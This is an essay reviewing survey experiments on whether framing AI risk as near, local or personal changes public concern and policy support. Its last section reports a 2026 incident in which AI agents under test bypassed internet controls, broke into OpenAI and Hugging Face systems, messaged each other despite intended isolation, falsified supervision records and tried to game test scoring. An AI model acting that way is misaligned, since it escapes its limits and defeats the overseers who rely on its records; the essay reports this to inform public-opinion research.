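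The question about taxes also mentioned the next generation, which may have made the request more effective. In the second experiment, with 1,269 parents, Gazmararian removed that mention and put unrelated questions between the request and the tax question. Parents who wrote about their hopes for their children became more willing to make sacrifices for the future (by 0.11 standard deviations) and more supportive of climate taxes and of paying extra for renewable energy, though the effect on support seemed smaller than in the first experiment.

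This is the best evidence that a long view can raise support for a costly policy. Data on real parents also suggest that it can. Gazmararian followed 9,500 Americans from 2010 to 2014 and estimated that becoming a parent raised support for immediate climate action by 4.3 percentage points. However, only 187 of them became parents, so the 4.3-point increase represents about eight people.

In a larger experiment, a simulated letter from the reader's own child was not an effective prompt. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, assigned American parents to read a factual report about two possible climates in 2050, a letter from a stranger living then, or a letter from their own child as an adult. An AI model wrote the letters, using the child's name, age and location for the personal version. The table compares each letter with the report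 for the 1,654 parents who read about both futures.

| Outcome | Letter from a stranger | Letter from own child |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people living in 2050 | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Support for a package of climate policies (1 to 7) | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Share donating a $0.50 bonus to plant trees | +3 points | +4 points |
| Perceived likelihood of the good future (1 to 7) | −0.42 | −0.30 |

The letters clearly increased empathy, but the differences in policy support and donations could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the child's letter's effect on policy support runs from −0.25 to 0.14, which rules out more than a small benefit. The stranger's letter produced about as much empathy as the child's, so closeness to the writer does not seem to have mattered.

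One explanation is that parents in every group were already thinking about their children, since the researchers recruited only parents and asked for their child's age before the experiment began. If so, the letters could add little, while Gazmararian's prompts could still have an effect. It may also matter that Zaval's participants and the parents in Gazmararian's study wrote about their own hopes, whereas these parents read a letter they knew no real child had written.

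The fall in the last row may also have weakened the letters' effect on support. Parents who thought the good future was more likely also supported the policies more, so the letters could have cancelled the benefit of empathy by making that future seem less likely. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned that analysis, and the link between optimism and support is only a correlation.

The letter task in the 63-country tournament, by contrast, raised policy support. Asking people to think or write about the next generation looks more promising than sending them a message from it. This may be harder to do for AI catastrophe, because an appeal to how future generations will remember us assumes they will exist, and extinction within a few years would mostly kill people who are already alive.

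### Does a later date leave time to act?

Presenting a catastrophe as near in time could make a sensible reader more concerned but less willing to support a long-term policy, because the policy may take effect too late. Suppose a law takes ten years to halve the risk of a catastrophe. The law would have time to work if the catastrophe were 20 years away, but it would do almost nothing if the catastrophe were three years away.

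Rickard suggested that the 2020 date might cause despair and helplessness, and Yang suggested that some dates might be "too close, too fear-inducing". Either suggestion could explain why conservatives preferred 2066, but neither is a finding.

Bolsen, Reifler and Shapiro, in *Discounting or Ideology?*, more directly varied the deadline for action. In 2013 they told 801 Americans that society needed to tax or cut greenhouse gas emissions, either with no deadline or "immediately", "within 1 year" or "within 10 years". On average, the deadline did not change people's willingness to cut their own emissions, or their support for an emissions cap or for more federal spending on climate change.

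Conservatives supported more spending when the deadline was later. The team's estimates imply that each step towards a later deadline raised support among the most conservative people by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale and lowered it among the most liberal by 0.09. Support for an emissions cap showed a similar pattern, but the estimated effects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

That agrees with the result for New York in 2066, but it doesn't show that conservatives wanted to give a policy time to work. Someone who dislikes taxes could prefer a later deadline simply because it postpones the tax. The pattern among conservatives is also inconsistent, since Wang and colleagues cite another experiment in which discussing the future consequences of climate change reduced action among Republicans.

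A deadline can raise support for action without making people give up. After a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, many news outlets announced that the world had 12 years to prevent catastrophe, and critics feared that this would cause despair. *Deadlines may be effective in building support for climate change action* (Wells, 2021) describes how Patrice Kohl's team at the University of Central Florida tested the message on more than 1,000 people. Compared with people who read nothing, those who read an article with the deadline thought climate change was more severe, supported more political action and felt more able to do something about it.

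Another group read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it. They also felt more able to act, but their support for political action was not clearly higher than that of people who read nothing. Wells reports no direct comparison between the two articles, so we can't conclude that the deadline article worked better. Twelve years is long enough to pass laws and build power stations, so people might react differently to a two-year deadline.

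Writers may be able to convey urgency without changing the date. According to King's College London, environmental threats feel closer and people support action more when a message gives the time left ("within 20 years") instead of the year ("by 2046"). The wording may help because it makes the harm feel near, or because it reminds readers that they have 20 years to prevent it.

None of these experiments fully tests the argument about time. Kohl's team asked whether people felt able to act, but used only one deadline. Bolsen's and Rickard's teams varied the date, but their published results do not show whether people thought a policy could still work. Researchers would need to vary the date and measure whether people think action can still work. The answer matters more for AI than for climate change, because some forecasts of advanced AI leave less time than governments usually take to pass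 and enforce a law. A survey experiment on AI has at least varied the date, with one version as late as 2060.

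## Does telling people that advanced AI is coming soon raise concern?

In the main experiment on this question, telling people that advanced AI would arrive sooner generally did not make them more worried or more supportive of government action. But the experiment was about job losses, and nobody appears to have published one that varies the date of an AI catastrophe.

The jobs experiment is in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), by Anil Menon, who works at the University of California, Merced (UC Merced), and Baobao Zhang, who works at Syracuse University. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace people in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third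 in 2060. A control group got no date.

Participants estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's. They also rated their confidence in those estimates, their worry about job loss, and their support for several policies.

| Outcome | Effect of an earlier date | Effect of the three texts together, against the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Expected date of automation | no meaningful change | slightly sooner, if at all |
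| Worry about job loss | generally no increase | increase |
| Support for a universal basic income | generally no increase | no change |
| Support for limits on automation | generally no increase | no change |
| Support for funding job retraining | generally no increase | no change |

The first row comes from UC Merced's own account, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), and the others come from Menon and Zhang's abstract. Press accounts make claims about the effect of the dates that the abstract does not support. UC Merced states at one point that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious", while ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports the opposite, that the 2060 text caused more worry than the 2026 one.

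The first row matters most for interpreting the rest. If people who read "2026" expected automation at about the same time as people who read "2060", the texts barely changed their beliefs about timing. The experiment is then a fair test of *telling* people that AI is coming soon, which is what a campaigner can do, but it is much weaker evidence of how people would react if they came to believe it.

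### How small an effect could the experiment have missed?

Assuming that Menon and Zhang split their sample evenly, each group had about 610 people. In standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between two such groups (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

√(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.057

An experiment has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true difference is about 2.8 times the standard error. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the other 0.84 raises the chance of reaching that threshold from 50% to 80%. With two groups of 610, the standard error is 0.057, so the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 × 0.057 ≈ 0.16.

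Climate messages have smaller effects than that, averaging 0.08 on attitudes in the meta-analysis by Rode and colleagues. To detect 0.08 with the same reliability, each group would need

2 × (2.8 / 0.08)² = 2,450 people

or 9,800 people in an experiment with four groups.

| Comparison | People | Effect it would detect 80% of the time | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text with another | 610 and 610 | 0.16 | 29% |
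| All three texts with the control group | 1,830 and 610 | 0.13 | 40% |
| Two larger groups | 2,450 and 2,450 | 0.08 | 80% |

These figures are for a simple comparison of averages. Researchers can do somewhat better by adjusting for things like age and party.

Even 2,450 people per group may be too few. The effect of 0.08 comes from comparing people who read a climate message with people who read none, and changing one date in an otherwise identical text probably has a smaller effect. For policy support, Rode and colleagues found an average effect of only 0.01, which would take about 157,000 people per group to detect.

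The null result rules out a large effect. The margin of error on a comparison between two of the texts is about ±0.11 standard deviations, so a non-significant difference must have been smaller than 0.11, and the true effect is unlikely to exceed 0.22. For a policy that half the public supports, 0.22 standard deviations is about 11 percentage points. The result is therefore good evidence that telling people "AI is two years away" would not raise support for a basic income from 50% to 65%. It is not good evidence against a rise to 54%, an effect of 0.08 that could still decide a close vote.

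### Why did only the 2060 text raise worry?

According to UC Merced, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that its forecast may have seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption.

There is a good reason why it might. Anyone who expects AI to replace them by 2026 must also expect to have been replaced by 2060, but plenty of people could expect it by 2060 and not by 2026. A nurse might put the chance at 2% by 2026 and 40% by 2060. If she had assumed that her job would always be safe, the 2060 text could also make losing it seem nearer. Many people do seem to start from that assumption, since only a minority of the Swedes whom Fors Connolly and colleagues surveyed expected artificial general intelligence at all.

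But Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how the credibility of expert forecasts affects attitudes, so this explanation is a conjecture. It also fits poorly with ScienceBlog's account, in which the worry is about losing a job *within the next decade*. If that describes the question correctly, believing the 2060 text gave people no reason to worry more, and perhaps a reason to worry less, because 2060 is well after that decade ends.

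A simpler possibility is that people reacted to the rest of the text and paid little attention to the date. All three groups read that experts expected machines to replace teachers and software engineers. That alone could have worried them, and the 2060 group's result may have reached statistical significance by chance.

Suppose all three texts raised worry by exactly 0.10. Each would have only about a 42% chance of producing a significant result, and in roughly a quarter of such experiments just one of the three would do so. To show that the 2060 text raised worry more than the 2026 text, Menon and Zhang would have to compare those two groups directly. If worry were 0.13 higher than in the control group after one text and 0.09 higher after the other, only the first result would be significant, but the 0.04 difference between the texts would be far too small to distinguish from chance.

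The pooled result supports the same conclusion. For the three texts together to raise worry significantly, their average effect had to be at least about 0.09. If the 2026 and 2030 texts had had no effect, the 2060 text would have needed an effect of about 0.27, more than three times the average for a climate message. More likely, all three texts worried people a little. This assumes that the pooled and separate results come from the same question. If they do, reading about automation mattered more than reading when it would come.

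### How believable is a near date?

In 2024, the 2026 forecast was an outlier among experts too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate was that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. The date in the 2026 text was 21 years earlier than that, and the date in the 2060 text was 13 years later.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues also asked 401 members of the public and several groups of experts how likely they thought each of three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 was. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can outdo every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent while matching the cost and reliability of human workers today.

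The public gave this an average probability of 18.1%, higher than the economists' 14.0% and the 12.6% from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. So the public is not especially sceptical, but most readers of a text that simply announces such AI by 2030 will still think it improbable. The survey took eight hours on average, and people who had thought about AI for that long may not resemble someone skimming a paragraph. Other questions get quite different answers, and Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected advanced AI much sooner.

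Readers can also believe that advanced AI is coming soon without expecting it to do harm. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed less about how capable AI would become than about what capable AI would do to the economy. The economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 5%, rising only to 6% when they assumed rapid progress. Someone who agrees with them could believe everything about the technology in a text like Menon and Zhang's and still not expect to lose their job to it.

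Asking people to *assume* a date avoids part of this problem. Karger and colleagues had participants forecast the economy twice, once based on what they expected and once assuming rapid AI progress. The public's median forecast for yearly economic growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.4% in the first case and 3.5% in the second. People evidently can work out what fast progress would mean without having to decide whether they believe in it. But Karger's team asked about policy support only once, without any scenario attached. To test whether timing affects that support, a researcher could ask half of a sample which laws they would want if human-level AI were to arrive in 2030, and the other half which they would want if it were to arrive in 2060. This would not test whether a campaigner could persuade people that AI will arrive soon.

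Particular dates also become more or less credible as they approach. The earliest date in the experiment has now arrived, so nobody can repeat the experiment with the same texts, and "within two years" now means 2028. AI systems are far more capable than they were in March 2024, and readers have had longer to look for effects on jobs. The evidence for those effects is mixed. Karger and colleagues describe American research that found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. They also describe Danish research that found a similar decline, but no strong link between it and whether firms had adopted AI.

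Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, based on a survey from June 2026, reports that Americans have also become more concerned about AI in general and about job losses in particular. Readers today might be less likely to disbelieve a near date for advanced AI, but it might also raise their concern less, because more of them are already worried.

### Why did policy support stay the same?

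Menon and Zhang's texts raised concern about technological unemployment but didn't raise support for any of the three policies named in the paper's abstract. This result is more discouraging for advocates than the similar one for climate messages, because a basic income or free retraining would directly help workers who fear being replaced, whereas a carbon tax costs its supporters money and mostly benefits others.

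A ceiling effect could explain part of this result. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 78.5% of the public wanted the government to pay for retraining, which leaves few people to persuade. But only 47.9% supported a universal basic income of $1,000 a month funded by a sales tax, which left plenty of room for support to rise. The two surveys sampled different people and described the policies differently, but support for basic income was low enough that a ceiling is unlikely to explain that result.

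A short timeline could also make some policies look pointless. Several economists in the same survey doubted that retraining and similar programmes could keep up if AI advanced faster than people could learn new skills. If ordinary readers reasoned like this, those who read the 2026 text should have favoured basic income, which the government can pay at once, over retraining, which takes years. Menon and Zhang found no general increase in support for either policy as the date got nearer.

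More probably, people's views on these policies depend on other things, such as what they think of taxes or of paying people who do not work. Becoming slightly more worried gives readers no particular reason to change their minds about those. Three earlier experiments by Zhang, summarized in Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), fit this explanation. Warning people about workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. It also did not reduce their opposition to globalization, as it might have if they had begun to blame machines instead of trade for lost jobs.

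Warnings about automation have now failed to change policy preferences in four experiments. Other warnings might still change them, because all four experiments gave people only general information about automation, and a reader can agree that AI threatens jobs while feeling safe in their own. Other researchers have told workers about the risk to their particular occupation.

### Has anyone varied the date of a catastrophe?

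No published experiment seems to have told randomly assigned groups different dates at which human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI could happen. Nor does any seem to have varied the date for artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, unless we count the "transformative AI" in Menon and Zhang's texts, which they presented only as a threat to jobs.

The large experiments closest to this question are by Hoes and Gilardi at the University of Zurich. According to Neuroscience News, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines differed in much more than when the harm would occur, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of timing.

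An unpublished trial by Fossett and colleagues (2026), *Anticipating AI*, may come nearer to answering this question. It is registered as an experiment on how beliefs about AI progress affect what people decide to learn. The researchers planned to finish in September 2026, and have kept the design confidential so that participants can't find out about it. The trial might vary how soon participants are told to expect advanced AI, and decisions about learning would be closer to real behaviour than anything Menon and Zhang measured. But its title suggests that the trial is about careers and skills, and it has no obvious bearing on fear of extinction.

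Some indirect evidence suggests that timing matters to people who are unmoved by the risk of extinction from AI. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and a survey found that 59% of Americans agreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons people gave for disagreeing. Some said that AI was not a threat yet, though it might become one, and many of these argued that other dangers were more imminent. Hearing that advanced AI is coming soon would answer their objection, if they believed it. It would not answer the 23.4% who rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction at all, or the 8.8% who thought AI would stay under human control. The reasons people give also may not show what would change their minds.

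It isn't clear whether a near date would raise concern about catastrophe more than concern about job loss. It might, because a catastrophe would affect people of every age. A 60-year-old accountant who expects to be retired by 2040 can ignore a forecast that AI will replace accountants that year, but not a forecast that it will kill everyone.

On the other hand, credibility should be a bigger problem. A reader has to believe both that the technology will come by the stated date and that people will then lose control of it, and an early date makes the first harder to believe. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of superhuman AI by 2029 and a 70% chance by 2060, and a 5% chance that it would be catastrophic in either case. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% for the 2029 forecast and 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5% for the 2060 one. The later forecast will worry this reader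 more if they worry in proportion to likelihood, but the earlier one will if they care mainly about the next few years.

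## Does making AI risk local or personal change views?

Warning workers that automation threatens their own jobs has changed their policy views in some experiments but not in others. Opposition to local data centres has risen in the United States while views of AI as a whole have stayed much the same. None of this evidence comes from messages about catastrophe. The results on jobs are only a partial guide, because extinction would kill everyone, whereas some people will keep their jobs despite automation.

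### Telling workers about their own jobs

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) asked roughly 4,300 American workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. About half the workers then saw a figure for their occupation next to their own estimate. This figure was the average answer that people in similar jobs had given to the same question in 2020, although Golin and Rauh told some of the workers that it came from expert economists at Oxford.

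Workers who saw a figure at least 50 percentage points above their own estimate wanted an average income tax rate 4 points higher than they otherwise would have. They also wanted a much larger universal basic income, by 77 log points. A logarithmic scale exaggerates changes that start from zero, so the typical worker may not have wanted more than double the amount, as that figure would suggest. Someone who goes from wanting no basic income to wanting $1,000 a month counts as a rise of about 690 log points, so one such person in every nine would produce the whole effect.

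Few workers got such a shock, and on average the figure was only 2.4 points above the worker's own estimate. Golin and Rauh estimate that a figure 100 points above it would raise support for redistribution by 0.22 standard deviations, so the average surprise would raise it by about 0.005 standard deviations (0.22 × 0.024). As with maps that show people whether their own homes will flood, the information alarmed some people and reassured others. Workers who got good news became less supportive of government retraining programmes.

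Golin and Rauh do not list a second estimate of risk among their outcomes, so it is unclear how much the figures changed workers' beliefs about their own risk. Before the experiment, workers whose estimates of that risk were 100 points higher scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on support for redistribution, about four times the effect of seeing the figures. Most of that link may have other causes, such as income or politics. But workers may also have moved only a quarter of the way towards the figure they saw, in which case fear of losing their job could explain the whole link.

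Baobao Zhang's earlier experiments changed what people believed about the risk of automation but not their policy preferences. According to *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), this was true of both general warnings and warnings about people's own jobs. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was a much bigger threat to jobs.

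In another American experiment, *Technology Threats to Employment, Issues, and Candidate and Party Preferences* (2022), researchers told some people how at risk their jobs were from technology. This did not appear to affect which issues people wanted candidates to prioritize. It made Republicans slightly more supportive of Republican candidates, but it did so whether their jobs were safe or at risk, so personal danger is unlikely to be the reason.

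Personal warnings may raise support for limits on technology more than support for redistribution. In an unpublished experiment, Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for classic redistribution. Gallego and colleagues had earlier found that information about technological risks raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. However, Golin and Rauh did find an effect on support for redistribution, and Menon and Zhang's warnings about "transformative AI" did not raise support for limits on automation.

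Workers may also be harder to surprise now. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that American workers put their chance of losing their jobs to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. If the 35% that Golin and Rauh found were spread evenly over ten years, the chance over two years would be about 8%. The questions differ, but many workers evidently already see the threat as personal and near.

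Two newer projects could help explain the mixed results. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, presented at a conference in April 2026, is an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about their own automation risk and measures their economic anxiety and policy support. Its published overview gives no results. *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* (Haslberger) is a planned study that would show 3,000 Americans and 3,000 Germans expert predictions about the economy and a simulated encounter with AI as a "coworker" or "competitor". That would allow a direct comparison of general and personal warnings.

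### Warning people about society instead

People can want the government to act on AI without feeling that their own jobs are at risk. In a preregistered experiment in late 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Three randomly chosen groups each read a different statement by a fictitious politician, and a control group read none. The pessimistic statement warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and higher productivity and promised to promote AI, and the balanced one combined the two.

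| Change from the control group, in percentage points | Pessimistic | Balanced | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | +6.7 | +4.0 | −2.6 |
| Mentions job losses when explaining why | +12.1 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
| Willing to sign a petition about AI | no clear change | −3.5 | −3.0 |
| Perceived chance of losing own job | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

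The second row is the best available sign that beliefs about AI's economic effects changed, because the researchers asked people directly about those effects only before they read the statements. Most people were already pessimistic at that point, with 66% of the control group expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs.

The rise in demand for intervention may not come entirely from worry about society. The pessimistic politician also promised to intervene, so some readers may have agreed with the promise. Support for specific policies on regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one, so that rise is even harder to attribute to the warning. About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy preferences.

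The pessimistic statement did not increase people's willingness to take political action either. The paper's subtitle says that politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential", but only the balanced and optimistic statements had that effect. The main exception was people over 65, who became 7.7 points more willing to sign a petition to protect workers after the pessimistic statement. Few of them have a job to lose, which again suggests that people respond to threats to others. But the researchers examined many groups, so this result could be due to chance.

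Personal experience of AI can make it seem less dangerous. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues had 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts do three work tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute, and encouraged about half of them to use the chatbot. Those encouraged to use it did not think their own jobs were at greater risk. They became more supportive of progressive social policies, but less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity and less supportive of government limits on it.

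This is the only one of these personal experiments that included a question close to catastrophe, and its result is the opposite of what advocates of presenting risks as near would want. But it brought people closer to the technology rather than to a harm. Doing a few tasks with a 2023 chatbot would also give people little reason to fear losing control of today's far more capable systems. Hartley and colleagues found that workers who used AI for ten more hours a week put their risk of losing their jobs 3.2 points higher, even compared with people in the same broad occupational group. Long use may teach people what AI can replace, but people whose work is easy to automate may also use it more.

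### When AI comes to town

Data centres, the buildings that house the computers that run AI, are the most visible local effect of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports on a survey that ended in July 2026, in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in the spring. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to affect the country badly went from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. The share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

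So people can turn against AI in their own neighbourhood without becoming more worried about AI in general. This is a problem for campaigners who hope a local story will lead people to worry about the larger danger. But these are repeated surveys rather than an experiment, so other news during those months could have offset any rise in general worry.

Many objections to data centres have nothing to do with what AI might do, so they give people no reason to think about extinction. In a Pew survey cited in *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), 39% of Americans thought data centres harmed the environment, 38% that they raised household energy costs and 30% that they made life worse for people nearby.

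Researchers disagree about whether opposition to data centres is partly opposition to AI. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes a randomized experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The institute concludes that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but judge a data centre by their view of the whole AI industry. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, concludes that people judge data centres much like other big industrial projects, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*. Both could be right, since AI became more controversial between the two studies.

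Polling by the consulting firm Milltown Partners fits the institute's view. Axios reports that few opponents of data centres live near one, and that 49% of respondents would support a temporary ban on building them, while only 34% would oppose one near their own home. If nearness were causing the opposition, we would expect more people to oppose a data centre near their home.

The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) comes closest to linking a local facility with the dangers of AI. In its poll of 1,007 likely voters, 57% opposed a data centre in their community if it came with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did if it came with safety guardrails. This suggests that views about AI safety can affect views of a local building. The case for local messages depends on the reverse effect, that thinking about a local building makes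 people worry about AI catastrophe, and none of these studies tested that.

AI can also benefit local areas. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, estimate that growing demand for AI workers raised the Democratic vote in American counties between 2020 and 2024, partly because voters rewarded the party in power for a stronger local economy. A message that makes AI feel local could therefore remind some readers of new jobs.

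### People close to the reader

Americans seem to worry about AI's effect on their own circle nearly as much as its effect on the country. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports a poll of about 2,500 working-class voters in which 73% worried that AI would cause job losses in the United States and 62% that it would affect them or people close to them. When Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans, a majority saw automation as a major threat to employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. The poll's inclusion of people close to the respondent may explain part of the difference, because someone with a safe job may well have a friend or relative without one. But the samples and questions also differed in other ways.

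Part of Golin and Rauh's experiment tested one kind of social closeness. Some workers heard that their figure came from Oxford economists, and others that it came from people "like you" in similar jobs. For each 100 points by which the figure exceeded the worker's own estimate, support for redistribution rose by 0.31 standard deviations when the figure came from similar people and 0.14 when it came from economists. A difference that large could easily arise by chance, and the test varied who delivered the warning rather than who would suffer.

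A message about a reader's children changes who is described as suffering. The evidence on climate change gives little reason to expect that alone to have a large effect, since a letter from the reader's own child increased policy support no more than a letter from a stranger did. Researchers could test this for AI by describing the same harm as happening to the reader's child, a neighbour's child or a child abroad.

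### Why is job loss an imperfect stand-in for extinction?

A personal warning about job loss gives people information that a general one does not. If a paralegal believes that AI will take 30% of all jobs and has no idea how safe hers is, her best guess for her own risk is 30%. If she then learns that AI will take 80% of paralegal jobs, her estimate rises to 80%. Her brother, a plumber, may learn that his risk is only 5%.

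Now suppose she believes there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone. Her own chance of dying that way is already 5%, so adding "you and your family" to the message gives her no new information about her risk. It can still make the danger more vivid or make her notice an implication she had ignored. If personal warnings about jobs work mainly by informing people, their success will make personal warnings about extinction look more promising than they are.

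The job experiments could also understate the effect of making extinction risk personal. A personal estimate of job risk reassures people in safe jobs, such as plumbers, which lowers the average effect, but nobody would learn from a personal message about extinction that they are safe. Self-interest also divides people over job losses, because a tax that supports displaced workers takes money from people whose jobs are safe. Preventing extinction would protect both groups, although limits on AI might hurt one more than the other.

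In this respect, the society-wide warnings that Battiston and colleagues tested may be a better guide to extinction messages than warnings about one's own occupation. People responded to the society-wide warnings without feeling more at risk themselves. But some AI catastrophes would affect some people more than others. If a power grid collapse killed a third of humanity, people who depend on dialysis machines would be at greater risk than most, and a personal message to them could include that fact.

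### Which combinations have researchers tested?

The table covers experiments that randomly gave people different messages about AI or automation. A dash marks a combination that none of the experiments described so far covers, though other experiments may.

| What changes | Job loss | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Time | dates from 2026 to 2060; at most slightly more worry with an earlier date, and no clear change in policy support | apparently no published test |
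| Place | — | — |
| Person | risk to one's own occupation; mixed effects on policy views | — |
| Likelihood | a risk figure above or below the worker's own estimate; more support for redistribution after bad news | — |

The data centre experiments do not test whether making job loss or catastrophe local changes views, because they concern the effects of a building. Participants in the ChatGPT experiment answered a question about a threat to humanity but received no description of one, so it does not test the effect of making catastrophe personal.

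The effects of making a risk more personal and making it seem more likely are also hard to separate. When Golin and Rauh told a worker that people in similar jobs saw a 60% risk, they made the threat seem both more personal and more likely. To test these effects separately, researchers could tell one group that 60% of all jobs will disappear and another that 60% of jobs like theirs will.

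## Does linking present-day AI harms to catastrophe make the catastrophe feel near?

Linking AI catastrophe to present-day harms could make the catastrophe seem more likely, but there is little evidence that it does. After AI agents broke into an outside company in July 2026, Americans were no more likely than before to expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) compared headlines about present harms with headlines about catastrophe, but none of the headlines linked the two.

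With no past AI catastrophe to point to, a campaigner can start from a smaller harm that has happened and argue that the same cause, in a more capable system, would lead to catastrophe. A linked version of the invented message about power grids might read:

> Last July, AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. A more capable system could escape in the same way and shut down power grids around the world.

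### What does the smaller harm change?

The message includes a date and a victim for the break-in but not for the catastrophe. It can still make the catastrophe seem more likely, because a reader who thought that AI systems simply follow instructions learns of some that did not.

How much this break-in should raise a reader's estimate of the risk depends on how much more probable such a break-in is in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 2%, or odds of 2 to 98. If the break-in is ten times as probable in the world heading for catastrophe, the odds become 20 to 98, a chance of about 17%. If it is twice as probable, the chance rises only to about 4%. If companies would be just as likely to have such a break-in either way, the chance stays at 2%. A reader can therefore accept every fact about the incident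 and still reject the conclusion that it makes catastrophe more likely.

Climate campaigners can more easily persuade people that recent disasters will be followed by others, because the next heat wave is the same kind of event as the last one. Anyone linking present-day AI harms to catastrophe has to connect two different kinds of event, such as the hacking of a company and human extinction.

Some present-day AI harms are much better evidence than others that AI could cause a catastrophe. Hiring software that copies the prejudices in old personnel records is harmful, but a more capable version would not obviously escape human control. An AI system that hides its actions from the people running it has more in common with the feared catastrophe.

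*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes a different connection: today's AI makes other dangers to humanity worse. For example, misinformation might leave a country less able to cope with a pandemic. This argument doesn't depend on AI becoming more capable, but the reader has to follow more steps, and the resulting disaster need not involve AI taking control.

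A mild example could also reassure people, as some flood maps did. Someone who had imagined killer robots may worry less after hearing about stolen passwords.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when run as agents, which work through a task by themselves over many steps. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

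Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research investigated separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Much of this is evidence that a larger loss of control could happen. No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. Some put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. People use records of what AI systems have done to supervise them. The agents looked for ways to falsify these records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

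The inference also requires the problem to get worse as AI improves. OpenAI reports that its models have cheated on tasks in more complex ways as they have become more capable. It also found that serious cases of unauthorized communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

But many details in the same two reports suggest an ordinary security failure. OpenAI had told the agents to hack software, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products, and it never intended to release the main model. Many of the agents had tasks with no solution, which gave them a reason to cheat. An OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening.

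The agents' goal also looks petty. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They had guessed wrong about the scoring, so the attack did not improve their results. This general kind of cheating is also old. OpenAI recalls a program that played a boat-racing game and learned to circle and collect the same targets instead of finishing the race.

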